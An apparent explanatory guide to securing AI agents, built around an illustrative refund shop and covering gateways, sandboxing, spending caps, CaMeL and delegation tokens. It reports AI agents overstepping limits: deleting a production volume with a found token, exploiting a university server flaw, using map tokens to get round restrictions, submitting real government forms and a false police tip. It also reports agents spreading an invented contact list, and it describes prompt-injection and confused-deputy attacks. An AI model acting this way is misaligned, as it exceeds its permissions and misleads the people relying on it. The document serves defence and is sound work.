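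Security specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, published guidance in September 2026 that treats default-deny rules, which block every tool call not explicitly permitted, as the most important design for securing agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* explains that these rules keep working even when the model misbehaves or an attacker has tampered with its prompt. However, they don't stop a permitted call made for a bad reason, such as a $40 refund on a false claim.

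In a subtler example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices detects that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination, as when an agent is allowed to both read private records and send email. Brooker warns that tools must not have side effects that an agent could exploit, because a gateway that approves a call cannot control what the tool then does.

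Sending doubtful cases to a person closes some of these gaps. But according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, people who have to approve everything soon approve by reflex, so AWS reserves approval for decisions with serious consequences. The shop could require approval for refunds above $200 and any second payment on an order.

### Isolated execution and restricted network access

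A gateway works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Isolated execution runs the agent in its own environment, often a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with separate files and memory). If the agent runs harmful code there, the code can damage the agent's workspace but not the host machine or the other agents on it. Network restrictions then block every connection except the one to the gateway.

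Isolating an agent protects only what is outside its environment. According to Abdelwahab, the PocketOS token was on the user's own machine, where the agent could read it, and a virtual machine containing a copy of the same files would have contained the token too. The shop should therefore start with an empty environment and add the files the task needs, rather than copy a developer's laptop and have to remember what to delete.

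An agent's output can also do harm outside its sandbox. A file the agent writes inside the sandbox may look harmless until a trusted program outside opens it and follows the instructions in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The head of a security company argued in SC Media that the incident showed the need for a boundary that covers every system that receives, trusts or acts on an agent's output.

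Network rules are coarse because they usually work by destination. Railway accepted requests to delete a volume at the same address as other requests, so a rule that let the PocketOS agent reach Railway for its staging work would probably have let the deletion through. An agent can also leak data to an approved destination. It might put a customer's card number into the address of a web page it requests, and whoever runs that site could read the number in their logs. One precaution is to let the agent open only links that a trusted source has returned, not ones it has written itself.

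### Rate and spending limits

Suppose the shop caps the payment tool at 15 refunds a minute, which leaves some room for busy periods. Over a 30-minute exposure window, at $40 a refund, the most it can lose is

15 × 30 × $40 = $18,000,

compared with $1.44 million at the tool's original limit (these figures, like all the shop's, are illustrative).

This bound assumes that refunds stay at $40 on average. Under a rule like the one in Brooker's sample code, a thief could make each refund just under $500 and take almost $225,000 in the same half hour without exceeding 15 refunds a minute. The shop therefore also needs to cap the total amount refunded at $600 a minute. The payment tool has to enforce both caps, because a thief who calls the tool directly would bypass a counter inside the agent's own program.

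A thief with a copy of the agent's credential can stay under the caps by stealing slowly. The agent normally uses 10 of its 15 refunds a minute, which leaves the thief five, or $288,000 a day. A daily budget of $600,000, slightly more than the agent's usual $576,000, would reduce that loss only to $200,000. The agent and the thief together would use up the budget after 16 hours and 40 minutes, and honest customers would get no refunds for the rest of the day. The shop could at least tell from this that something was wrong, but the loss still depends mostly on how soon someone notices.

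Caps also have to count the damage they are meant to limit. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer alleges that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A limit on deleted files could have stopped that early, but a limit on tool calls might not have, because a single command can delete a whole folder. A rate limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where the agent made only one destructive call. For single destructive actions, a delay such as Railway's 48 hours is more useful than a cap.

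### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup limits the damage only if the agent can't destroy it along with the original. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends immutable backups, which nobody can alter or erase for a fixed period, in storage that the agent's credentials can't open. A common rule is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy at another site. Vallas notes that this rule fails if a compromised agent can still reach the supposedly offline copy. His company sells hardware for disconnecting networks, but what happened at PocketOS supports his point, at least for ordinary backups.

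Copies held by one provider can also disappear together. Google Cloud once deleted the data of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, even though it had replicated the data across regions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* reports that UniSuper had backups elsewhere. An agent with an administrator's key could do the same damage, though no agent was involved in this case.

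Backups can restore the shop's order records, but they can't recover money it has paid out or make leaked addresses private again. If the latest copy is three months old, the shop has to rebuild three months of bookings by hand. If the agent has been writing false entries for weeks, recent backups will contain them too, so the shop needs older copies as well as recent ones.

### Dividing the agent into compartments

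Shipbuilders divide a hull with watertight walls so that one hole floods only part of the ship. The shop can do something similar by running ten copies of its agent, each with its own credential and its own tenth of the customers. It caps each copy at 1.5 refunds a minute, or three every two minutes, and $60 a minute. If someone steals one credential, the loss over 30 minutes is at most

1.5 × 30 × $40 = $1,800.

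The compartments limit losses only if they are actually separate. A thief who finds all ten credentials in one settings file can again reach the whole $18,000, and so can one who steals an administrator's key that works in every compartment. The payment tool must also reject any refund that one compartment requests for another compartment's orders.

Compartments reduce the worst theft more reliably than they reduce the average loss. If each of the ten credentials is as likely to be stolen as the single one was, the shop will suffer ten times as many thefts, each a tenth of the size. The shop still benefits because it avoids a large loss all at once and can keep nine-tenths of its refunds running while it deals with the affected compartment. Small compartments are also more likely to delay customers at busy moments. If claims arrive at random, a single cap of 30 refunds every two minutes would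 delay some customers in about 1% of those periods, but each compartment's cap of three would do so in about 14%.

The bound returns to $18,000 if the fault lies in something all ten copies share. Suppose they run the same model with the same prompt, and a change to the prompt makes the agent accept any claim that mentions a lawyer. All ten copies then pay false claims up to their caps, a total of 15 a minute. AWS warns that every update to a model, prompt or tool can introduce new ways to fail. The shop can limit this risk by giving each change to one compartment first and watching it for a day before updating the other nine. That won't catch a weakness that was there from the start. Using different models might help, but only partly, since some of the injections in the public competitions worked on models from several companies.

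### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some combinations of access are dangerous even when each part seems reasonable. An agent that reads messages from strangers may read an injected instruction. If it can also see private data and contact the outside world, the instruction could cause it to send that data to an attacker. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". AWS's *Agentic security* recommends designing systems so that no single component has all three kinds of access.

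Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a limit. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something outside itself or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as communicating. It therefore covers a prompt injection that makes an agent pay money or alter a record without leaking anything.

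Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to the attacker. The designer can stop the attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, by giving it no access to a real inbox, or by having a person approve each message to an unfamiliar address. Meta also allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through a session. For example, it might research a question on the open web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's internal systems.

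The refund agent has all three properties. It reads customers' messages, sees their orders and pays out money, and taking away any one of these costs the shop something:

- Without A, customers would fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a menu. Nobody could inject an instruction, but nobody could explain an unusual problem either, and an ordinary program could process the form without an AI model.
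- Without B, the agent couldn't look up an order to see whether a claim was genuine.
- Without C, a person would approve every refund, which at 30 seconds each would keep five people on duty around the clock.

Meta also allows another reliable check, which makes a compromise possible. The payment tool could release a refund automatically only after the warehouse has scanned the returned item, and send every other claim to a person. If one claim in ten has no return (again an illustrative figure), that person would have one claim a minute to review, which would take half their time. Customers returning items would have to wait for their parcels to arrive before getting their money. Another option, which takes more engineering, is to separate the part of the system that reads messages from the part that decides on payments.

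Meta concedes that the rule will be hard to apply to some popular uses, such as background agents, for which stopping for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that a person may click through a warning without reading it. The rule covers only prompt injection, and neither Crane nor Railway reported that anyone planted an instruction for the PocketOS agent to find. On that evidence, the agent could access sensitive systems and change them but received no hostile input, a combination that Meta's rule permits. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, which at PocketOS would have meant a token that could edit web domains and do nothing else.

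## Handling bad data and failing tools

Even with its access limited, the refund agent still decides which claims to pay, and it decides from whatever its tools return. That data can be missing, stale, malformed, wrong but plausible, or deliberately hostile. Each fault needs its own check, because a perfectly formatted reply may be an hour old, and a lie may have arrived a second ago. (The settings below are illustrative, like all the shop's figures.)

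### Five kinds of bad data

Missing data does the most harm when it looks like a valid answer. Suppose the agent asks the ledger for earlier refunds on an order and gets an empty list. There may have been no refunds, or the query may have stopped halfway. A format contract, a written description of what every reply must contain, can distinguish the two cases. It could require each ledger reply to include confirmation that the search finished, and the gateway, which checks every call the agent makes, could treat any reply without it as an error. The agent should then wait or ask again, and never assume that no refund has been made. This check can't detect a refund whose record never reached the ledger, because the search would still finish properly.

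An agent can guard against stale data by setting an age limit. With a five-minute limit, it would have rejected the ledger copy that stopped updating at 09:00 from 09:05 onwards, so it would have held the 10:00 claim instead of paying it then and again at noon. The limit must run from the time the source last confirmed its records, not from the time the agent read them. A ledger with no new payments looks the same as one that has stopped updating, so the shop needs the ledger to write a timestamped test entry every minute. A second payment could still be made within the five minutes the limit allows, so the payment tool should check the ledger itself, not a copy, just before paying.

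Malformed data breaks the format contract, for example, when an amount contains the letter O instead of a zero. An ordinary program would reject it, but a model may guess the intended value, and if its guesses are usually right, nobody will learn that the source is broken. The gateway should therefore reject malformed replies before the model sees them. This won't catch a well-formed value with the wrong meaning. If a software update switches the order database from dollars to cents, a $40 purchase appears as 4000, which is a valid number. The contract can require a unit with every amount, but that helps only if the database labels its units correctly.

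A record can also be current, well formed and false. The usual remedy is to check a second source. If a customer writes that she sent her shoes back, for example, the shop checks whether the warehouse scanned the parcel. How much this helps depends on whether both sources can be wrong together. If each is wrong about 1 claim in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same claim only once in 10,000. But if the warehouse system copies the customer's form, the rate stays at 1 in 100. When the sources disagree, a person should look at the claim, because the disagreement alone doesn't show which source is right.

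Someone trying to deceive the agent will write data meant to pass all these checks, so the shop also needs provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from and what has handled it. The gateway labels everything it passes to the model, so a fake head-office notice inside a customer complaint is still labeled as a customer complaint. Messages from other agents need labels too, even when the shop runs those agents.

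A label shows where data came from, but not whether it is true. A single label can also be too coarse for a whole record. An order from a shop's own database may include a delivery note that the customer typed, so the shop should label each field separately. Labels are easy to lose when a model summarises several documents, so software outside the model has to carry them over and give anything derived from several inputs the label of the least trusted one.

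### What each piece of data may justify

Labels have no effect until the gateway uses them to decide which calls to allow. The shop can fix in advance the evidence that each action needs:

| Evidence | Actions it may support |
|---|---|
| A message from anyone | Open a refund case, ask for details |
| A message from the logged-in account that placed the order | Read that order, reply to the address on it |
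| The above, plus current records showing the purchase and no earlier refund | Prepare a refund for a person to approve |
| The above, plus a warehouse scan of the returned item | Pay up to the purchase price, to the original card |

An unverified message can open a case but can't move money. Opening a case does the shop little harm, and anyone on the staff can close it again.

Applied strictly, though, the rule about the least trusted input would block every refund, since every refund starts with a customer's message. The shop needs a way to raise its trust in individual values. When the customer supplies an order number, the gateway confirms that her account placed that order. The agent can then use the number as if it came from the shop's own records, while the rest of her message remains untrusted. The gateway takes the amount and the card number from the order, never from the message.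 A thief who has taken over a customer's login can still request a refund, but the money will go to the customer's card.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Rules like these judge one action at a time. An injected instruction can also change which actions the agent attempts, and in what order. CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) that addresses this problem. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a different one reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend CaMeL, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describe how it works:

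1. A planning model receives the trusted user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter calls a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag, called a capability, that travels with it.
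5. Security policies, which are also short programs, check the tags to decide whether a tool call may go ahead.

An injection that reaches the quarantined model can corrupt the value it returns, but it can't send instructions back to the planner.

CaMeL assumes a trusted user, but the refund agent's users are strangers. The shop would therefore have to write the request itself, such as "process the next claim under the refund policy". The plan might extract an order number from the message, look up the order, check for a warehouse scan and make one payment. A fake notice with instructions to refund everything in the account would then have little effect, because the plan contains a single payment and the interpreter takes only an order number from the quarantined model. The notice could still cause that model to return the wrong number.

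According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, outside data can't make the agent depart from its planned calls, provided the quarantined model has no control over which branch of the plan runs. The split alone doesn't guarantee that the values inside those calls are safe, so CaMeL also needs policies. One policy might stop the agent from emailing a confidential document to an unauthorised recipient, even if the quarantined model took the address from an injected message. Someone has to write these policies, and attacks they don't cover may still succeed.

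Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and chat accounts. It also has 629 security tests in which an attacker has planted an instruction in data that a tool returns. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about a twelfth.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this kind of drawback comparatively modest and reports that CaMeL was much more secure than three simpler defences: spotlighting, which marks untrusted text; tool filtering, which removes tools that the task doesn't seem to need; and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. The paper also expects the drawback to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some of it seems unavoidable, though, because the planner has to write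 its program before any data is read. For example, a plan that covers only refunds can't help a customer who turns out to want a different size.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL can lose track of untrusted data when a program skips a branch. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "pay" and changes it to "review" if the customer's message says the parcel is missing. If the message doesn't say that, the program skips the branch and the variable keeps its trusted tag, even though the message decided the outcome. *The LLMbda Calculus* also notes that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, a proof that its tracking catches every forbidden flow, and that its inventors called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Debenedetti and colleagues had described CaMeL's completed tasks as solved with provable security, which on this evidence was too strong a claim.

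Separating planning from reading still removes the easiest way to hijack an agent. But CaMeL doesn't protect against accidental errors, such as an out-of-date ledger.

### Time-outs and retries

When a tool doesn't respond at all, the first question is how long to wait. Suppose 99.9% of the payment tool's replies arrive within three seconds. With a three-second time-out, the agent would give up too early on about 14 of its 14,400 payments a day. A ten-second time-out would allow time for most of those replies, but each call would take ten seconds to fail whenever the tool was down.

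Retrying a failed request makes sense when a tool is briefly busy, but not when it returns a refusal such as "permission denied", since the same request will get the same answer. An immediate retry adds work for a service that may be failing because it is overloaded, so engineers make each wait longer than the last, for example one second, then two, four and eight. They also add a random amount to each wait so that copies of the agent that failed together don't all retry at the same time.

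Retrying a payment needs more care than retrying a query, because the first attempt may have gone through. Each payment request should carry a number that lets the tool recognise a repeat and return the original result instead of paying again. This makes the payment idempotent, meaning that repeating the request has no further effect. The gateway should derive the number from the claim rather than the call. Otherwise, if the model writes a new call after a time-out, that call will get a new number and the tool will pay the customer another $40.

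Retries also multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose the model tries a payment up to three times. For each of those tries, the gateway makes up to three attempts, and for each of these, the software library that sends the gateway's requests makes up to three more. One refund can then produce

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls.

At 10 refunds a minute, the payment tool could receive up to 270 calls a minute when it is least able to handle them. The problem is easy to miss because three attempts is a sensible setting for any one layer. The model's own retries are the easiest to overlook, because no programmer wrote a loop for them. The shop should let only one layer retry, preferably the gateway, and have the others pass the error on. This reduces the maximum from 27 calls per refund to three.

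### The circuit breaker

Increasing the delay between retries protects a service from one repeated request, but new claims keep arriving and generate more requests. A circuit breaker stops calls to a failing service and tests the service before resuming them. When closed, the breaker lets calls through and counts failures. When open, it immediately refuses every call without contacting the service. When half-open, it lets a trial call through and uses the result to decide whether to close or open again.

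Suppose the shop sets its breaker to open after 5 failures in the last 20 calls, wait 60 seconds and then allow one trial call. The payment tool works normally until 10:00:00, then returns errors until 10:10:00. The agent attempts one payment every six seconds, with no retries.

- At 10:00:24, the fifth payment fails and the breaker opens. New claims wait in a queue.
- At 10:01:24, the breaker allows one trial call. It fails, so the breaker stays open for another 60 seconds.
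- The breaker repeats this every minute. The trial at 10:10:24 succeeds, and the breaker closes.

The payment tool receives 14 failing calls during the outage. Without the breaker, it would have received 100, or as many as 2,700 with three layers of retries. By the time the breaker closes, 104 claims are waiting. If the tool still allows only 15 refunds a minute and 10 new claims arrive each minute, the agent needs about 21 minutes to catch up.

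If 1% of calls fail at random, a run of 20 will almost never contain five failures. If 10% fail, any given run of 20 has only about a 4% chance of containing at least five. But the breaker checks the latest 20 after every call, so it would open about three times an hour even though 90% of payments were going through. A higher threshold would avoid these interruptions, but the breaker would take longer to open in a real outage.

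A breaker counts only what its owner defines as a failure. The frozen ledger answered every query promptly, so an ordinary breaker would have stayed closed all day. The shop should make the gateway count stale and malformed replies as failures too. The breaker should run in the gateway, where the agent can't bypass it. Each tool needs its own breaker, so that a broken payment tool doesn't stop the agent from answering questions about orders. The shop can decide separately whether an open breaker should also put the whole agent into a more restricted mode.

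### What models did when their tools failed

An agent that meets an open breaker may improvise instead of waiting. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around limits in a web-fetching tool.

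Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an evaluation in which an unreleased research model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model went to the government's actual website and submitted the real form. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website and that nobody considered them. These may be the same submissions, but Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved.

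The server case also began with a broken tool. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific task when a university's public analysis tool returned an error. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) recounts that the model looked for another way and found a script on the site that could retrieve any file on the server. It used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's machine, and finished its calculations there.

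Other models ran into a restriction rather than a fault. Claude Mythos 5 was trying to use a local government's property map to work out where someone had taken a photograph. It could click through web pages only to a limited extent, so it took access tokens from the map's settings file and queried the server directly. The map sends that file to every visitor's browser, so this was much less serious than using a stolen key. But the pattern is the same as at PocketOS, where a coding agent hit an obstacle, found a credential and used it.

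Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence and says many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The practice form case fits that description well, because the model could no longer complete its task as given and the real form was the closest substitute.

An agent can also submit false information when no tool has failed. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page had described no suspect. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic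 AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A default-deny rule is meant to prevent this kind of failure, which the list of prohibitions did not.

The police's spam filter caught the tip, so homicide investigators never received it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October. ITmedia dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The filter had contained the harm, but neither the police nor Anthropic knew at the time that a false tip had been submitted.

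Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it disclosed in July and September. It has nevertheless cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Previously, the cut-off covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. Anthropic has also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted its web tools. It is removing or repairing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. In its report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, Search Engine Journal notes. The US government has also responded by requiring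 AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*.

Anthropic's new detection and blocking measures stopped every reported case when the company tested them. This is limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases and the next workaround may look different. The report also gives little idea of how often models behave this way. Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour, so a few bad runs could be a small fraction of the total. A controlled experiment would run the same tasks with working and broken tools and compare how often the agent broke a rule. Models sometimes stop on their own. Mint reports that in one of the July intrusions, an unreleased Anthropic model ended its attack when it identified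 its target as a real organisation.

### Giving every error a permitted next step

The shop can't count on the agent to stop, and a bare error message leaves it to choose what to do instead. Each error should therefore state what went wrong, whether anything has already changed, and what the agent may do now. For the refund agent, the permitted steps might be:

| Error | Permitted next step |
|---|---|
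| The ledger's reply is too old | Put the claim in the queue |
| The order number matches nothing on the account | Ask the customer once, then pass the claim to a person |
| A payment timed out | Look up the status of that request number, but send no new payment |
| The circuit breaker is open | Queue the claim and tell the customer to expect a delay |
| A tool refuses permission | Stop work on the claim and alert a person |

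The wording alone won't be enough. In one Anthropic evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. The gateway therefore has to enforce the permitted step by refusing every other call on that claim until the error clears. If the payment tool is down, the agent then can't issue store credit instead, split the refund in two or search the settings files for another key. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a similar safeguard. When a model tries to escape a test environment, a classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

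Some claims will wait longer under this rule, including a few that an inventive agent would have settled correctly. The shop also has to accept "could not finish" as a proper result without marking the agent down, or the next round of training or prompt changes will favour workarounds again. For the practice form, the permitted next step would have been to end the run and report that the form hadn't loaded.

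## Acting when an identity or another agent may be compromised

Checking data and handling errors properly won't help when a valid request comes from someone who has stolen the refund agent's credential, or from a trusted agent that has been misled.

### What an agent's identity consists of

An agent proves its identity with a secret key or with a token, which is a short digital document, signed by a trusted service, that lists what the holder may do. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, so anyone with a copy gets the same access. The agent also acts for somebody, and *Bounded Agents* (2026) traces its authority back to a person who started the task. The paper calls the agent a "non-human identity", which has credentials and permissions but no intent of its own.

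A delegation chain records that authority. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines the chain as a series of tokens, the first granted by a human user. Each token lists the agent granting authority, the agent receiving it, the permitted actions and an expiry time. It also contains a hash of the previous token, a kind of fingerprint that no longer matches if someone replaces that token. At the refund shop, the head of customer service might authorise a coordinating agent to handle claims. The coordinator authorises the refund agent to pay them, and the refund agent authorises a small helper agent to look up orders.

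A complete record of this chain of delegation doesn't limit what each agent in it can do. *Bounded Agents* notes that OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a user, can record who acted for whom but doesn't compute a smaller set of permissions at each step. If the refund agent passes on its own token, the helper that looks up orders can also pay refunds.

### How an identity becomes unreliable

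In the simplest case, an attacker steals an agent's keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies say in their May 2026 guidance that this can happen when organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them badly. Sharing also makes a theft harder to deal with. If ten copies of the refund agent use one key, the payment log shows the same name for all of them, and the shop can't cut off the affected copy without stopping the other nine. An impostor may not need to steal anything, because he can publish an agent or tool under a name similar to a trusted one.

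A permission can also remain in force after the reasons for granting it no longer hold. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker later takes over the component. The agent still relies on the cached decision to allow access, so the attacker can use account functions that should have required a new check each time, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

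A confused deputy is a privileged agent misused by someone with fewer privileges. In the agencies' procurement scenario, an attacker reaches contracts and payments through a minor tool. He lacks the authority to approve payments, so he sends carefully worded requests to the purchasing agent, which has that authority and carries them out. In another of their scenarios, an insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it and nothing checks whether the insider's do.

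Something similar could happen at the refund shop if it ran a separate chat agent that wasn't allowed to pay refunds. A customer could persuade the chat agent to tell the refund agent that a $180 claim has been approved. The refund agent would then pay, and the payment tool would allow it because the refund agent's credential is valid. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that language models are especially prone to this because developers don't generally train them to question the authority of whoever sends an instruction. They also describe a variant in which an agent without the necessary permission launches a second agent that has it.

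### Narrowing authority at every step

The agencies' guidance and recent research support much the same procedure:

1. Give every agent its own identity. The shop keeps a register of agents and refuses any key that isn't on it. Each copy of an agent needs a separate entry, and so does each helper that an agent starts.
2. Check authority at every request. A central service decides on each call from current permissions, and takes into account whom the agent is acting for.
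3. Allow delegation only to narrow. The refund agent can give its helper permission to read one order, but not permission to do anything the refund agent itself can't do.
4. Issue tokens that expire quickly.
5. When revoking an agent's authority, also revoke everything it has passed on.

Checking the original requester's rights as well as the agent's prevents the confused deputy problem. The payment tool would reject the $180 refund because the request began with a chat agent that can't authorise payments.

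*AgentCap* (2026) describes how software can enforce these rules. The software rejects a token as malformed if it claims more authority than its parent, without considering the merits of the request. To check a chain, it works back from the last token to the first, confirming that each signature is valid, that each step narrowed the permissions, and that no step has been revoked. It never relies on an earlier validation of the chain. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists other ways to limit a grant, such as capping the number of further handoffs or requiring several people to approve it.

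These checks take very little time. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, reports checking a compact token in 0.049 to 0.189 milliseconds, depending on the programming language. In a trial with several agents, the protocol added 0.086% to the total delay. It also rejected all 600 attacks in the paper's own tests, though these covered only six categories.

Revoking an agent's access is more complicated when agents share a helper. Suppose the order-lookup helper also works for a delivery agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that removes one link between agents and keeps a shared agent available as long as another independent chain still authorises it. The shop could then cut off the refund agent without stopping deliveries.

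A helper may also keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop signal pass down to every helper, and that each helper have a limited lifespan in case the signal doesn't arrive. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) covers the period when there is evidence of trouble but nobody has revoked anything yet. It lets a security event at either end of a delegation restrict what the connected agents may do for that task.

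Few of these designs have much evidence from real use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) placed only two papers in its category for identity and delegation. One of them gives a formal argument that a single unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it. An organization that carefully issues tokens to nine agents but lets a tenth join under a shared password may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

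### How long a token should last

A thief who copies a token can use it until it expires or the shop revokes it. Suppose he takes the refund agent's token as soon as the shop issues it and uses the whole cap of 15 refunds a minute, at $40 each (illustrative figures again). If the token lasts 60 minutes, he can take

15 × 60 × $40 = $36,000.

If it lasts five minutes, he can take

15 × 5 × $40 = $3,000.

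A theft at a random moment in the token's life would cost half as much on average.

Both figures assume that the thief can't renew the token. If he can use the stolen token to get a new one, or also finds the key that the agent uses for renewal, the token's lifetime doesn't limit the loss, which continues until someone notices. The shop should keep the renewal key in the gateway, where neither the model nor the files it can open will expose it. The shop can also tie each token to its sender, so that a copy is useless without the sender's key. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the gateway, because the gateway will keep receiving new tokens until the shop revokes its authority.

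For high-impact actions, the agencies go further and recommend issuing credentials only when they are needed. The shop could issue a separate token for each payment, valid for one order and one amount. A thief who copied a token couldn't use it to take money for himself, because the tool would pay only the customer's card, and only once.

The drawback of shorter-lived tokens is that the shop depends more on the service that issues them. Hourly tokens need 24 renewals a day, five-minute tokens need 288, and using a new token for each payment takes 14,400 a day. If the agent renews each token halfway through its life, an hourly token will outlast any outage shorter than 30 minutes, but a five-minute token is only certain to outlast one shorter than two and a half minutes.

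### When the identity service is down

The gateway then has to refuse requests it can't verify or rely on permissions it checked earlier. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports a bit of both. It recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default, and also that they keep some functions running when others fail. It doesn't say which actions belong in which group. The shop can decide by how much harm an action could do and whether it can be undone:

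| Action | While the identity service is down |
|---|---|
| Open a refund case | Continue |
| Read the order for a case already open | Continue for up to 15 minutes on the last permission |
| Pay a refund | Refuse, and queue the claim |
| Start a helper or grant new permissions | Refuse |

Refusing payments during a ten-minute outage would cause a backlog like that from a ten-minute failure of the payment tool, which takes about 20 minutes to clear. Relying on cached permissions would avoid the delay, but a thief with a stolen token could take up to $6,000 while the shop could not revoke it centrally. An attacker who knew the shop extended old permissions during outages would also have a reason to cause one.

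The balance changes when refusing commands is itself dangerous. An agent that runs a cold store could spoil the stock by rejecting every command for an hour. The operator might therefore let the agent use cached permissions to keep adjusting the temperature within a narrow range, and review the log afterwards.

Cached permission should apply only when the identity service doesn't respond. If the service refuses a request, the refusal stands. The gateway should also keep its own list of revoked tokens and update it about every minute, so that tokens the shop has already revoked stay blocked during an outage.

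### How errors pass from agent to agent

Even when no identity has been compromised, an agent may send false information to other agents. *Maat* (2026) gives the example of an agent that invents a discount, which a second agent puts on a well-formed invoice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced such errors through recorded runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the original mistake and the first visible symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, which acted on it.

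Errors can spread through files as well as messages. Reid and colleagues recount an episode from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked Claude Sonnet to find the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error from spreading.

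In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) showed with two commercial coding agents that a cheaper helper can make a strong agent easier to fool. They built a store of files about 180 fictional facts and planted forged records next to the genuine ones. Each forgery was dated before the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 accepted the most elaborate forgery once in 180 attempts when it read the files itself. It accepted the forgery 75 times when it had to send the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them, and never when the helper was another copy of Opus 5. OpenAI's Codex showed the same pattern with a different forgery, a fake note from a senior archivist. GPT-5.6 Sol never accepted the note when it read the files itself, but accepted it 44 times in 180 when the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra read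 them.

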